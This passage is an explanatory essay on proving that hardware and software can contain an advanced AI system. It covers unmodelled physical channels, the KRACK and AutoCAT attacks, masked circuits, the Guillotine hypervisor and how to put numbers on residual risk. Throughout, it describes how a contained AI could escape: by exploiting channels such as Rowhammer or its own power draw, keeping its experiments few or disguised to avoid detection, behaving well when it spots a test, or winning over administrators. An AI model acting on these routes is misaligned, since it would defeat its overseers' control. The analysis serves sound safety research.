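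- People cannot state exactly what they value in that domain, so they cannot forbid all the bad variants at once.

In the example chip, *X* is sending an unapproved message through the gate, and *X*′ is using any other route to the network. The domain at the gate is not rich in the relevant sense, because the engineers can describe all 2²⁵⁶ messages and the proof covers every one. For the rest of the machine, they can say that no information should leave, but they cannot list every physical process that might carry it.

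Arbital recommends letting an AI act only in ways people have approved in advance, instead of banning bad actions one by one. The chip's approved list does this for messages. Nobody can do the same for physical effects, because a running server has to draw current, switch wires and give off heat, and each of these varies with what the AI computes.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who still knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. In the most worrying cases, the agent relies on facts that people don't know. Someone in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house could understand a plan to run river water over its surfaces, but would have no reason to think an air conditioner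 would work if shown a sketch of one. People write threat models, and they are unlikely to include a strategy that they would fail to recognise.

Real machines allow many such strategies. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists ways to win a chess game that are not chess moves, such as bribing the opponent, switching the pieces when nobody is looking, or making badly designed circuits behave as a radio. According to the notes in *rich domain*, an evolutionary search built a radio out of transistors to obtain a clock signal. Thompson's evolved circuit also used effects that were missing from the chip's digital model.

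Omohundro, who defends provable safety, agrees with its critics about the threat but disagrees about whether better models can solve the problem. In a forum discussion, he wrote that weak models are often good enough against a typical human, whereas powerful AI adversaries will look for weaknesses in the design model and try to exploit them. He also distinguished uncertainty that the adversary can influence from uncertainty that it cannot. Engineers can use ordinary probability for the strength of steel beams from an honest mill, but the old failure statistics no longer apply if an adversary can alter how the mill makes the beams.

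Omohundro also gives a reason to doubt the comparison with the 11th century, when people did not know the laws that an air conditioner depends on. Physicists now have equations that correctly predict every experiment at energies below about 10¹¹ electronvolts, away from extreme gravity. A chemical bond involves less than 10 electronvolts, so a computer operates far inside the range where the laws are known.

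Knowing the physics of the hardware gives less protection than it might seem to, because a superhuman AI system would only have to work out a consequence of that physics that its designers missed. Rowhammer, for example, involves no unknown physics, but engineers can know every law that governs a memory chip without having worked out that a program can flip bits in nearby rows by opening one row a hundred thousand times in a few milliseconds.

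### A device with twenty channels

A simple model separates the adversary's contribution from the device's. Suppose that a device has 20 excluded channels. Each is usable with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the adversary finds any given usable channel with probability *q*. An adversary needs only one, so its chance of escape is

1 − (1 − *pq*)²⁰.

If *p* is 2%, an adversary that finds a tenth of the usable channels escapes about 4% of the time, and one that finds all of them escapes about 33% of the time. Greater intelligence cannot raise the rate above 33%, because the other 67% of such devices have no usable channel.

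| Share of usable channels the adversary finds | Chance of escape if *p* is 2% | Chance of escape if *p* is 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 18.2% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 33.2% | 3.9% |

Because only the product *pq* matters, making each channel ten times less likely to be usable reduces the risk as much as facing an adversary that finds a tenth as many channels. A low *p* is easier to establish than a low *q*, because engineers can test and improve their device but cannot measure *q* for a system more capable than any they have. The cautious choice is to set *q* to 1 and check whether the resulting upper bound is acceptable.

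All these numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. The 20 channels must include those nobody has thought of. If the engineers know of 20 but the device really has 60, the ceiling is 70%. The value of *p* is also uncertain, because "usable" must mean usable by the best adversary that physics allows. If a human team fails to get a signal out through the power supply, that shows only that this team could not use the channel.

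The assumption of independence matters too. Suppose instead that one design error would make all 20 channels usable at once, and that there is a 2% chance of that error. An adversary that finds everything now escapes 2% of the time. An adversary with a one-in-ten chance of finding each channel escapes in

0.02 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 1.8%

of cases, which is almost as often. Capability makes the most difference when usable channels are few and unconnected, as they probably would be on a carefully built guard chip.

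### How human attackers behave

*RSA founders give perspective on cryptography* (Kabay, 2004) describes a lecture in which Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of the RSA cipher, said that "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated." He knew of no major security failure in which the attackers had relied on heavy mathematical analysis of a cipher, because they had usually found something easier. American state and local investigators had a similar experience in 2002, when they encountered encryption in 16 of about 1,300 wiretaps and it never stopped them from getting the evidence they needed.

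Other attackers have also avoided the strongest part of a system. Bond and Clayton extracted the IBM 4758's keys through its ordinary commands, without attacking its drill-resistant enclosure. Testers of verified software found most of the faults outside the verified parts.

Such cases are good evidence that attackers go around a strong defence, but weaker evidence that more capable attackers find more ways around it, since an attacker who has found one easy route has little reason to look for another. The history of WPA2, the protocol that protects most Wi-Fi networks, is more useful here because the same flaw was open to everyone for years.

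When a laptop joins a protected network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005, researchers published a proof about this four-way handshake, He, Sundararajan and colleagues' *A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS*. They showed that the key stays secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. Separate proofs covered the encryption that follows. In simplified form, the laptop encrypts packet number *n* as

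*C* = *P* ⊕ *S*(*K*, *n*),

where *P* is the data, *S*(*K*, *n*) is a random-looking string of bits that depends on the key and the packet number, and ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. These proofs assume that the laptop never uses the same packet number twice with one key. If it does, the random-looking strings are identical and cancel out:

*C* ⊕ *C*′ = *P* ⊕ *P*′.

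An eavesdropper who can guess one packet, perhaps because it is a standard request, can then read the other.

In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed how to force this to happen:

1. The attacker gets between the laptop and the access point and lets the first three messages through.
2. The laptop sends the fourth message, installs the key and begins to send encrypted packets.
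3. The attacker blocks the fourth message, so the access point assumes that its third message got lost and sends it again.
4. The laptop receives the third message again and reinstalls the same key, which resets the packet number to its starting value.
5. The laptop's next packets reuse numbers that it has already used with that key.

The attack does not contradict the 2005 theorem, because the attacker never learns the key or impersonates either side. Vanhoef explains in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* that the proof did not model when a device should install the key. The encryption proofs assumed that packet numbers never repeat, but the handshake proof did not guarantee this. According to *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), nobody seems to have looked closely at how the two parts were connected. The seL4 proof and the processor proof have a similar gap between them, because each leaves the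 AI system's own timing to the other.

The flaw went unnoticed for 12 years after the proof, although Vanhoef calls the idea behind the attack "rather trivial in hindsight" and reports that every Wi-Fi device was vulnerable to some version of it. He came across the flaw while rereading familiar code for another paper. *Falling through the KRACKs* partly blames the Wi-Fi standard, which was hard for outside researchers to obtain and lacked a formal description of the handshake. The standard is also more than 3,000 pages long (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020, *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*). A shortage of patient attention seems to have delayed the discovery more than the difficulty of the idea did. An AI system that could read the whole standard and check how each mechanism affects every other would depend much less on luck.

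In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found further flaws that defeated both the official repair and the one they had suggested. Cremers and colleagues then modelled the handshake, the encryption, a power-saving mode and the interactions between them. Their model reproduced the known attacks, and they proved that some of the later repairs block those attacks and many others. In terms of the channel model, the early repairs left several usable channels open, and better modelling closed them.

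WPA2 is an imperfect stand-in for a containment device. It is far more complicated than a guard chip should be, and Cremers and colleagues describe the 2005 work as "proof sketches", which are less rigorous than a machine-checked proof. Real devices also differed from the standard. Windows and iOS violated it by ignoring a repeated third message, which happened to make them immune to the main attack, though not to a related one.

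### Search by machine

*AutoCAT* (Luo, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used reinforcement learning to search for leaks in processor caches. In its guessing game, a victim program loads an address that depends on a secret. An attacking program, controlled by a neural network, can load an address of its own, let the victim run, or guess the secret. It observes only how long its own loads take. Correct guesses earn a reward, while wrong guesses and extra steps are penalised. Over training, the network gradually came to favour the sequences of actions that had earned the most reward.

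The network found attacks without needing the details of the cache's design. It rediscovered standard ones, including one in which the attacker fills part of the cache, lets the victim run, and then checks which of its own data has disappeared. It also found a new attack, named StealthyStreamline. On real processors, StealthyStreamline leaked information up to 71% faster than the best earlier attacks of a similar type, and it evaded a detector that relied on the processor's event counters.

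seL4's confidentiality proof leaves out cache timing, so this automated search exploited an excluded channel better than human experts had. But the researchers had already chosen the channel, knowing that caches leak. They also defined the possible moves and told the network whether each guess was right. The result supports the claim that a stronger search gets more out of a known channel, but it is weaker evidence about unknown ones. Thompson's experiment is more relevant to those, although his search program could rearrange the hardware directly.

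AI agents also got past restrictions in several companies' test environments in 2026. The published accounts describe failures of software isolation, network filters and test set-ups, with no hardware containment proof involved.

### Obstacles for a contained system

A contained system, however capable, works under conditions that could keep *q* small. Lack of feedback may be the most important. Suppose that an escape depends on six settings, each with ten options. If the AI system can check each setting separately, it needs at most 60 trials. If it learns only whether all six are right together, it may need a million. If it gets no feedback, it cannot tell when it has succeeded. Unless an accomplice finds a way to reply, an AI system that tries to signal through the power supply gets no feedback, because the signal arrives somewhere it cannot observe.

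The lack of feedback is much better protection against leaks than against faults inside the AI system's own machine, because a program can check for those faults itself. To test for Rowhammer, it writes known data to memory, opens nearby rows many times, and reads the data back. It can also measure its own speed if it has access to a clock. The AI system may need fewer experiments than Thompson's search, which began with random circuits and no knowledge of physics, since much of the research on hardware attacks is public and could be in its training data.

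Experiments also risk discovery. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that layers of imperfect defence can still be worth having for this reason. They imagine two people trying to keep a message from an increasingly capable AI system. The pair move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio signals, adopt ciphers designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. Each layer makes the AI system use more time, computing power or energy, and gives people more opportunity to notice it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

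The number of experiments matters a great deal. If the operators have a chance *d* of noticing each one, the AI system gets through *m* experiments undetected with probability

(1 − *d*)ᵐ.

If each experiment has a 0.1% chance of being detected (*d*), an AI system has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 experiments undetected and less than a 1% chance of completing 5,000. If it can work out a plan that needs only ten, its chance is 99%. A more capable system would presumably need fewer experiments and be better at disguising them as ordinary work.

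Detection also requires monitoring the right thing, and engineers are unlikely to monitor a channel that nobody has thought of. As a partial answer, Omohundro suggests detecting attempts to push the equipment outside the conditions in which its model is valid. An alarm that sounds whenever voltage, temperature or memory traffic leaves the range the engineers tested could catch an attack they had never imagined, but not one that works within that range.

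Some routes are closed, or nearly closed, to any adversary. Arbital gives the example of a pebble thrown on Earth, which has some gravitational influence on the moon but offers no effect that anyone could plausibly isolate and control. Information theory gives a more exact limit for a noisy channel. If a signal has bandwidth *B* and the ratio of signal power to noise power is *R*, then under standard assumptions about the noise, no code can reliably carry more than

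*B* log₂(1 + *R*)

bits per second, however clever the sender and receiver are. With a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and a signal a thousand times weaker than the noise, the limit is about 1.4 bits per second. An AI system with a terabyte of weights would need roughly 176,000 years to send out a copy of itself. It could still send about 5.7 megabytes in a year, which is plenty for instructions to a confederate. The formula also applies only to a channel whose signal and noise somebody has measured.

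An AI system will seek out the excluded channels only if it is searching for something that an escape would provide. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky in the comments on Arbital that he read such problems mainly as arguments against certain designs, such as an AI that pursues an explicit, directly defined goal. If developers avoid those designs, the AI system may never look for a way out. Yudkowsky thought the alternatives would probably also turn out to maximise something once specified in detail.

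A containment device is meant to work even if developers fail to prevent an AI system from wanting to escape, so its designers can hardly assume that the developers succeeded. An AI system could also use an excluded channel without wanting to escape. AutoCAT's network was trained only to guess secrets quickly, and Thompson's program only to improve a score. If developers reward an AI system for finishing tasks quickly, and some pattern of memory access happens to flip a bit that lifts a restriction on it, training could reinforce that pattern even if no one, including the AI system, intended to break the containment.

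## Extending the proof and weighing what remains

Some researchers hope to close the excluded channels by including them in the proof. The most ambitious are Tegmark and Omohundro, who want proofs that both hardware and software are secure against every attack that physics allows.

### Hardware that runs only proved programs

The programme relies on *proof-carrying code*, which comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a specification. *Provably compliant hardware* would run a program only after verifying its proof. An AI system could write the program and the proof, but not the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro would start with nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then move on to the processors that run advanced AI and the factories that make them.

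They expect most of these programs will not be neural networks, whose workings seem too messy to verify. Developers would let a neural network learn a skill and then extract what it had learned into conventional code. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, says in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small network with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools. A containment proof avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require proving anything about how the AI system works, but it depends just as much on the hardware half of the programme.

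Tegmark and Omohundro list that half among their open problems. They argue that engineers can approximate any physical device as a computation, so the task is to limit the approximation error and work out what that limit implies for the device's behaviour. They also want a proof that a device's sensors detect every physically possible attack. The sensors might measure temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields, and a formal contract would specify when the device must warn other devices or erase its secrets.

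If the wires in the mesh of the example chip's case are 0.2 millimetres apart, a straight drill wider than that must hit one. This simple theorem holds at every point on the mesh, but it does not cover a narrower drill, a solvent, or a laser aimed through the silicon, each of which would need its own sensor and its own argument. Tegmark and Omohundro also acknowledge that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any device, and that attackers can easily put hardware out of action if it disables itself when disturbed.

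### What a missing proof implies

Tegmark and Omohundro argue that only proof is enough to establish safety. Even the largest computer has a finite number of states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI system may find. They base this on Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies them.

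For the example chip's formal model, the conclusion is correct and doesn't need Gödel. A search can begin with the starting state, add every state that some message leads to, and repeat until no new states appear. The stored list never changes, so there are at most 2²⁵⁷ states, and the search must end. If some step releases an unapproved message, the path to that step shows how to cause a violation. Otherwise, the finished record is a proof of safety. Nobody could write out a record that long, however, so engineers who have looked for a proof and failed cannot conclude that a violation exists.

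The argument does not carry over from the formal model to the device. Suppose the engineers' axioms describe the comparator and the gate but omit the starting state. A chip that starts with its gate open satisfies these axioms, so safety cannot be proved from them, even though every real chip may start with its gate closed. An omission had the opposite effect in the worked example of the gate, where safety could be proved only because the equations left out the disturbance *f*. A computer has finitely many states if engineers count only its bits, but those bits summarise voltages that vary continuously.

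A weaker claim is still true. If the formal model is accurate but safety does not follow from it, a violation exists, and an adversary that searches better than the designers may find it first. That is a good reason to want a proof, but it does not make the formal model accurate.

### A description with room for error

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, deals with accuracy more directly. It proposes that every safety guarantee should have a safety specification, a verifier, and a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The guarantee can be a proof, or an upper limit on the probability that the system violates the specification. The paper's definition requires the world model to include all future effects relevant to the specification and, where feasible, to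 overestimate them.

Overestimation allows a description to be wrong in detail and still support a valid proof. Let *R* be the set of things that the device and its surroundings can really do, *W* the set that the world model allows, and *S* the set that the specification permits. The verifier proves that *W* lies inside *S*. Then

*R* ⊆ *W* and *W* ⊆ *S* ⇒ *R* ⊆ *S*.

For Rowhammer, *W* could allow any bit within a few rows of a given row to flip once a program has opened that row a certain number of times. Engineers would not need to know which cells were weak. But if *W* allowed any bit to flip at any time, the gate bit could flip too, and the proof would fail. The engineers therefore have to make *W* large enough to contain *R* but small enough to fit inside *S*. They can prove that it fits inside *S*, but only experiments and physical reasoning can support the claim that it contains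 *R*.

Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather work out directly what could go wrong. He is right that showing *R* ⊆ *W* is the same problem in another form. However, critics have something definite to attack when *W* is written down, and the proof then covers every combination of events inside it, including ones nobody would have thought to examine.

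Dalrymple and colleagues cite bridges as an example of what good models can do. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of structures later helped reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. This is impressive evidence for engineering models in general, but bridge designers don't usually face an adversary searching for a load they overlooked.

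### The dispute over physics

Andrew Dickson, another critic, argues in an online essay that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. In his view, physics, chemistry and biology do not have complete sets of rules that a prover could use, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He cites a Google project that spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. He adds that a person who receives a proof about a machine cannot easily confirm that the proof describes the machine in front of her, down to each transistor and wire.

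Dickson's examples include equipment that makes DNA to order. He says that to prove a new virus was harmless, scientists would have to simulate its effect on entire human bodies over several years. A guard chip is a far easier subject for a proof because its designers need to understand silicon, wires and a power supply. They need a description of a brain only if they want the proof to cover the people who read the output.

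Omohundro's reply on physics is that the basic laws are known at the energies that matter here. On starting conditions, he points out that engineers can often prove a limit without predicting exactly what will happen. He gives the example of a weight on a spring, which obeys

*m* × acceleration = −*kx*,

where *m* is the mass, *k* is the stiffness of the spring and *x* is the distance from the resting point. If *v* is the weight's speed, its total energy is

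*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*².

*E* changes at the rate *v*(*m* × acceleration + *kx*), which is zero by the first equation. Since ½*kx*² can never exceed *E*, the distance is at most √(2*E*/*k*). With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre and at most half a joule of energy, the weight stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point forever. The engineers can establish this from an upper limit on the energy without knowing the weight's exact position.

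This answers the objection about measurement well, but the calculation assumes that nothing adds energy. An AI system that could push the weight slightly at the right moment in each swing would violate that assumption. Without friction, adding a thousandth of a joule per swing would raise the limit to about 17 centimetres after 1,000 swings. The engineers would also have to prove something about the pushes.

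*Interval arithmetic* is a related way to handle imprecise measurements. If the supply voltage is between 0.95 and 1.05 volts, engineers calculate the range of possible delays in a circuit and check that even the longest fits within a clock cycle. The ranges can become uselessly wide. For *x* between 0 and 1, a simple program calculates that *x* − *x* lies between −1 and 1, because it treats the two terms as if they could be different numbers. Splitting the range of *x* into ten pieces narrows the answer to between −0.1 and 0.1, but takes ten times as much computation. Another participant in the debate argued that the ranges would be worthless for a large neural network. Omohundro replied that better provers can keep track of how variables are related, and that his approach does not require bounds on a neural network, which has far more parts than a guard chip.

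### A lock that nobody can pick

Omohundro also says that a formal security claim always concerns a specified class of attackers. The widest class contains every agent that obeys the laws of physics. A narrower class might contain anyone at the front of a door with mechanical tools. He and Ben Goldhaber have proposed a lock with a proof that such attackers cannot pick it. People pick ordinary locks by feeling how the parts that check the key respond. Omohundro would separate the part that senses the key's shape from the part that checks it, so that nothing an attacker can reach depends on the right key's shape.

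A commenter asked whether a key-shaped electronic device that adjusted its own cuts and sensed the pressure on them would count as a lock pick. Omohundro answered that a good design should resist that too. But even a correct proof about mechanical tools would offer no protection against a tool that its definition left out.

Hatfield-Dodds offered to bet at ten-to-one odds that the project would fail, and one of Dalrymple's co-authors accepted. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a verified design and made at least three copies of the lock. The co-author later put the chance of success below 10%, because no relevant project had started in six months. This low estimate is better evidence that little work goes into such proofs than that they are impossible.

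### Masked circuits

Cryptographers' proofs already partly cover one physical channel, power consumption. An attacker who measures a chip's power consumption learns something about the values on its wires. In 2003, Ishai, Sahai and Wagner's *Private Circuits* represented such attackers by an adversary who can read a limited number of wires, which is called the *probing model*. According to *aLEAKator* (2025), a circuit is secure against *d* probes if every set of *d* values it computes, taken together, is statistically independent of the secret.

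The defence is *masking*. To store a secret bit *s*, the chip picks a random bit *s*₀ and keeps two shares, *s*₀ and

*s*₁ = *s* ⊕ *s*₀,

where, as before, ⊕ gives 1 if the two bits differ. Each share on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *s* is, so one probe reveals nothing. Two probes reveal *s*, since *s* = *s*₀ ⊕ *s*₁. A stored bit that is split into *t* + 1 shares is safe from *t* probes.

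Computing with shares is harder. To find *a* AND *b*, the circuit must combine four products:

*ab* = *a*₀*b*₀ ⊕ *a*₀*b*₁ ⊕ *a*₁*b*₀ ⊕ *a*₁*b*₁.

Suppose it combined the two middle products first. If *a* and *b* are both 0, then *a*₀ = *a*₁ and *b*₀ = *b*₁, so the two products are equal and the wire always carries 0. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, the wire carries 0 and 1 equally often. An attacker who probed this one wire over many runs could tell the two cases apart. The circuit avoids this by first adding a new random bit *r*:

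*c*₀ = *a*₀*b*₀ ⊕ *r*

*c*₁ = ((*r* ⊕ *a*₀*b*₁) ⊕ *a*₁*b*₀) ⊕ *a*₁*b*₁

The two copies of *r* cancel when someone combines *c*₀ and *c*₁, but each wire on its own is independent of *a* and *b*.

This protection requires a lot of computation. Coron and Spignoli, in *Secure Wire Shuffling in the Probing Model*, note that the running time of masking grows with the square of the number of probes. They present an alternative whose running time grows linearly, but in their tests on the AES cipher it was faster only against 6,000 probes or more. The 2003 construction also leaves unprotected the simple blocks that split the inputs into shares and recombine the outputs. Lifshits (2006), in *Private Circuits*, explains that the adversary is not allowed to probe these blocks.

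The probing model also assumes that each wire carries one value per clock cycle. In a real circuit, signals arrive at different times because wires differ in length and transistors differ in speed, as *MaskedHLS* (2024) describes. A gate's output can therefore change several times before it settles, and each extra change is called a *glitch*. If *r* arrives late at the circuit for *c*₁ and its wire is still at 0, the circuit briefly computes *a*₀*b*₁ ⊕ *a*₁*b*₀, the combination that the designers added *r* to avoid.

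In 2005, Stefan Mangard, Norbert Pramstaller and Elisabeth Oswald reported measurements of a chip they had built with one unmasked and two masked versions of AES. The masked versions leaked too, because glitches at the outputs of their logic gates defeated the masking.

Researchers responded with a stronger adversary. In the extended probing model, as *Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) explains, a probe on a wire reveals every value that feeds into it, back to the last register, where signals wait for the clock. A probe on *c*₁ would therefore reveal both *a*₀ and *a*₁, and so *a*. Designers can repair the circuit by storing two of the values in registers before they use them, as the square brackets indicate:

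*c*₀ = *a*₀*b*₀ ⊕ [*r* ⊕ *a*₀*b*₁]

*c*₁ = *a*₁*b*₁ ⊕ [*r* ⊕ *a*₁*b*₀]

A probe on *c*₀ now reaches *a*₀, *b*₀ and a stored value that looks random to anyone who doesn't know *r*.

This still leaves out *transitions*. If a register holds *s*₀ in one cycle and *s*₁ in the next, the energy it uses depends on whether the bit changed, and therefore on *s*₀ ⊕ *s*₁, which is the secret. The robust probing model that *aLEAKator* describes can include glitches, transitions or both.

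| What a probe reveals | What the proof still assumes |
|---|---|
| The settled value of one wire | No glitches, no transitions, a limited number of probes |
| Everything back to the last register | No transitions, a limited number of probes |
| The same, plus values from the previous cycle | Wires do not disturb one another, a limited number of probes |

The limit on the number of probes is also vulnerable. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (2020) describes a laser technique that reads all of a chip's registers in a single snapshot, so extra shares no longer help. *Private Circuits II*, by Ishai, Prabhakaran and colleagues, extended the theory to adversaries who change the values on wires. Earlier work on such attacks had assumed that some part of the circuit was safe from tampering.

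*Fresh Masking Makes NTT Pipelines Composable* (2026) gives machine-checked proofs for hardware that runs a newer kind of cryptography, but it doesn't use the strongest threat model. Its proofs cover an adversary who reads one wire per clock cycle, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about glitches or transitions, which it describes as strictly harder.

A masked chip that resists the extended model is much harder to attack than an unmasked one. For containment, masking could protect a guard's signing key from an attacker with a probe, but it would not stop an AI system from signalling through its own power use.

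### Removing what the AI system could exploit

Mickens and colleagues often avoid the need for a proof by removing the shared hardware. Their design, Guillotine, is a *hypervisor*, a layer that supervises other software on the same machine. An ordinary hypervisor shares processor cores and caches with the programs it supervises, so those programs can learn about it from the traces it leaves. Guillotine would run the AI system and the hypervisor on separate cores with separate caches and memory, and no wire would lead from the AI system's cores to the hypervisor's memory.

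To use a network or a disk, the AI system would write a request in a small shared area of memory and signal a hypervisor core, which would examine the request and carry it out if it was reasonable. A hypervisor core could also pause the AI system's cores, read their memory and prevent them from running new code. Because the hypervisor has few tasks, Mickens and colleagues think engineers should formally verify it.

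If there is no shared cache, engineers no longer have to prove that one is harmless. They still have to check that nothing else is shared, which is usually easier to do from the design. Some sharing would probably remain. For example, the two sets of cores might use the same power supply, and the AI system could measure how quickly the hypervisor answers its requests.

Guillotine also prepares for the possibility that its isolation fails. It has six levels:

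1. The AI system works normally within the basic restrictions.
2. The hypervisor limits its inputs or outputs, or records more of what it does.
3. The AI system loses all outside connections but keeps running, so that staff can examine it.
4. The machine loses power, and switches physically disconnect its cables.
5. The switches damage the cables, so that somebody has to replace them before the machine can run again.
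6. Fire, flooding or an electromagnetic pulse destroys the equipment.

On its own, the hypervisor can only move the machine to a stricter isolation level. The hypervisor and the administrators' console exchange regular signals, and if the signals stop, the machine goes to the fourth level. Loosening the isolation takes five of the seven administrators, but any three can tighten it. To prevent the administrators from shutting it down, an AI system would therefore also have to win over five of them.

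Cutting a network cable stops an AI system from sending data through it, even if every proof about the machine is wrong. It doesn't block other routes or recover data that has already left. If the cut is delayed by ten seconds, a gigabit line can carry out 1.25 gigabytes in that time.

The decision to cut it depends on the administrators or on a program that detects misbehaviour, which Mickens and colleagues include in the trusted computing base. They treat this detector as a black box and only sketch how it might work. It has to read data that the AI system wrote, so a flaw in it could let the system attack the hypervisor. Guillotine is a proposal, and Mickens and colleagues acknowledge that any discussion of such defences is speculative.

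### Putting numbers on the doubt

However far engineers extend a proof, they need a way to weigh the assumptions that remain. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide one. They were writing about disasters that experts consider extremely unlikely, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. A calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. For a containment proof, let *A* mean that all the assumptions hold, including those about the specification and the checker. Then

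P(breach) = P(breach | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(breach | not *A*) × P(not *A*),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

In their own example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term alone is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Even if the report had called the catastrophe impossible, making the first term zero, the total would still be one in a million.

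If all of a containment proof's assumptions hold, a breach is impossible unless the theorem itself allows a small chance of one, for example that the AI system guesses a key. Suppose this chance is 10⁻⁶, that there is a 5% chance that some assumption is false, and that the AI system would then escape half the time. The risk is

10⁻⁶ × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

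| Change | Risk of a breach |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Reduce the chance that the theorem allows from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ | 2.5% |
| Halve the doubt about the assumptions, from 5% to 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Halve the chance of escape when an assumption is false, from 50% to 25% | 1.25% |

The proof is still valuable. If an unproved design had a 20% chance of a breach even when all its assumptions held, the total risk would be about 21.5%. A proof would reduce that to 2.5%, and a stronger theorem of the same kind would then add almost nothing. A better physical description, such as the extended probing model, reduces the doubt about whether the assumptions hold. Guillotine's cut-offs mainly reduce the chance of escape when something else has failed.

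Dickson makes a similar point about Mars missions, roughly half of which have failed. He cites an analysis in which software accounted for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would have reduced the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

Ord and colleagues divide the doubt into three parts: whether the underlying theory is adequate (*T*), whether the model derived from it is adequate (*M*), and whether the calculations are correct (*C*). They assume that errors in calculation are independent of the rest, so that

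P(*A*) = P(*T*) × P(*M* | *T*) × P(*C*).

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg think that a one in a thousand chance of error per simple calculation is not unreasonable, and they cite studies in which hospital staff got 1–2% of drug doses wrong. A proof checker makes P(*C*), the probability that the calculation is correct, very high. P(*T*), the probability that the underlying theory is correct, is also high for the physics of ordinary electronics. Most of the doubt in a containment proof therefore lies in P(*M* | *T*), the probability that the formal model is adequate given the theory, and in the specification, which needs its own factor.

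A second argument helps if it can hold when the first is wrong. As with several administrators, the benefit is limited by any assumptions the two share. Two guard chips in a row, however different, would both depend on the honesty of an engineer who updated both lists.

### Why the doubt is hard to measure

The 5% and 50% figures are invented. If the doubt could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, and the chance of escape anywhere from 10% to 100%, the risk is between 0.1% and 20%, which is too wide to use in deciding whether to switch the AI system on. The ranking of the changes in the table is much more reliable, because halving the doubt roughly halves the risk for any values in those ranges.

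Ord and colleagues use retractions of scientific papers as a rough guide to how often arguments fail. They infer from a statistical model of medical journals that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower limit, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Nobody has comparable figures for containment proofs, and what to count as a failure is open to dispute. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) reports five new vulnerabilities in CE Labs' cryptographic libraries, while CE Labs says that nobody has found a bug in the verified code itself. Counting failures per library would give a much higher rate than counting only those in the verified parts, and operators run the whole library.

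Testing does not settle the matter either. If a device survives *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, as long as future conditions resemble the trials. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely in tests. That result may no longer hold if other drivers learn to behave more aggressively around the car. An AI system could create the same problem deliberately by behaving well whenever it recognised a test.

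The chance of escape after an assumption fails is even harder to estimate, because an adversary picks the fault that helps it most, while a random chip fault usually helps nobody. Operators can avoid estimating this chance by setting it to 100%, as the channel model did with the adversary's skill. The risk is then at most the probability that an assumption fails plus 10⁻⁶, or about 5% here, and operators need to estimate only that probability.

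An extremely small figure for the first term should not reassure anyone. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist put the chance of a black-hole disaster from the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The paper argues that the chance of an error in such an estimate is far larger than the estimate itself. A containment proof whose theorem gave a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ would have the same weakness.

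*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk managers often have to work with imprecise and contested expert judgements, and have no alternative when they must choose. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to draw on. For containment, experts could at least judge each assumption separately, and people who did not design the device could review their judgements.

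Omohundro suggests following cryptographers, who base many systems on a few standard assumptions that researchers can test in many settings. A shared assumption attracts more scrutiny, but if it turns out to be false, every system that relies on it fails at once. He also wants a precise estimate of the probability that each assumption is true, but he does not think the philosophical groundwork for one exists yet.
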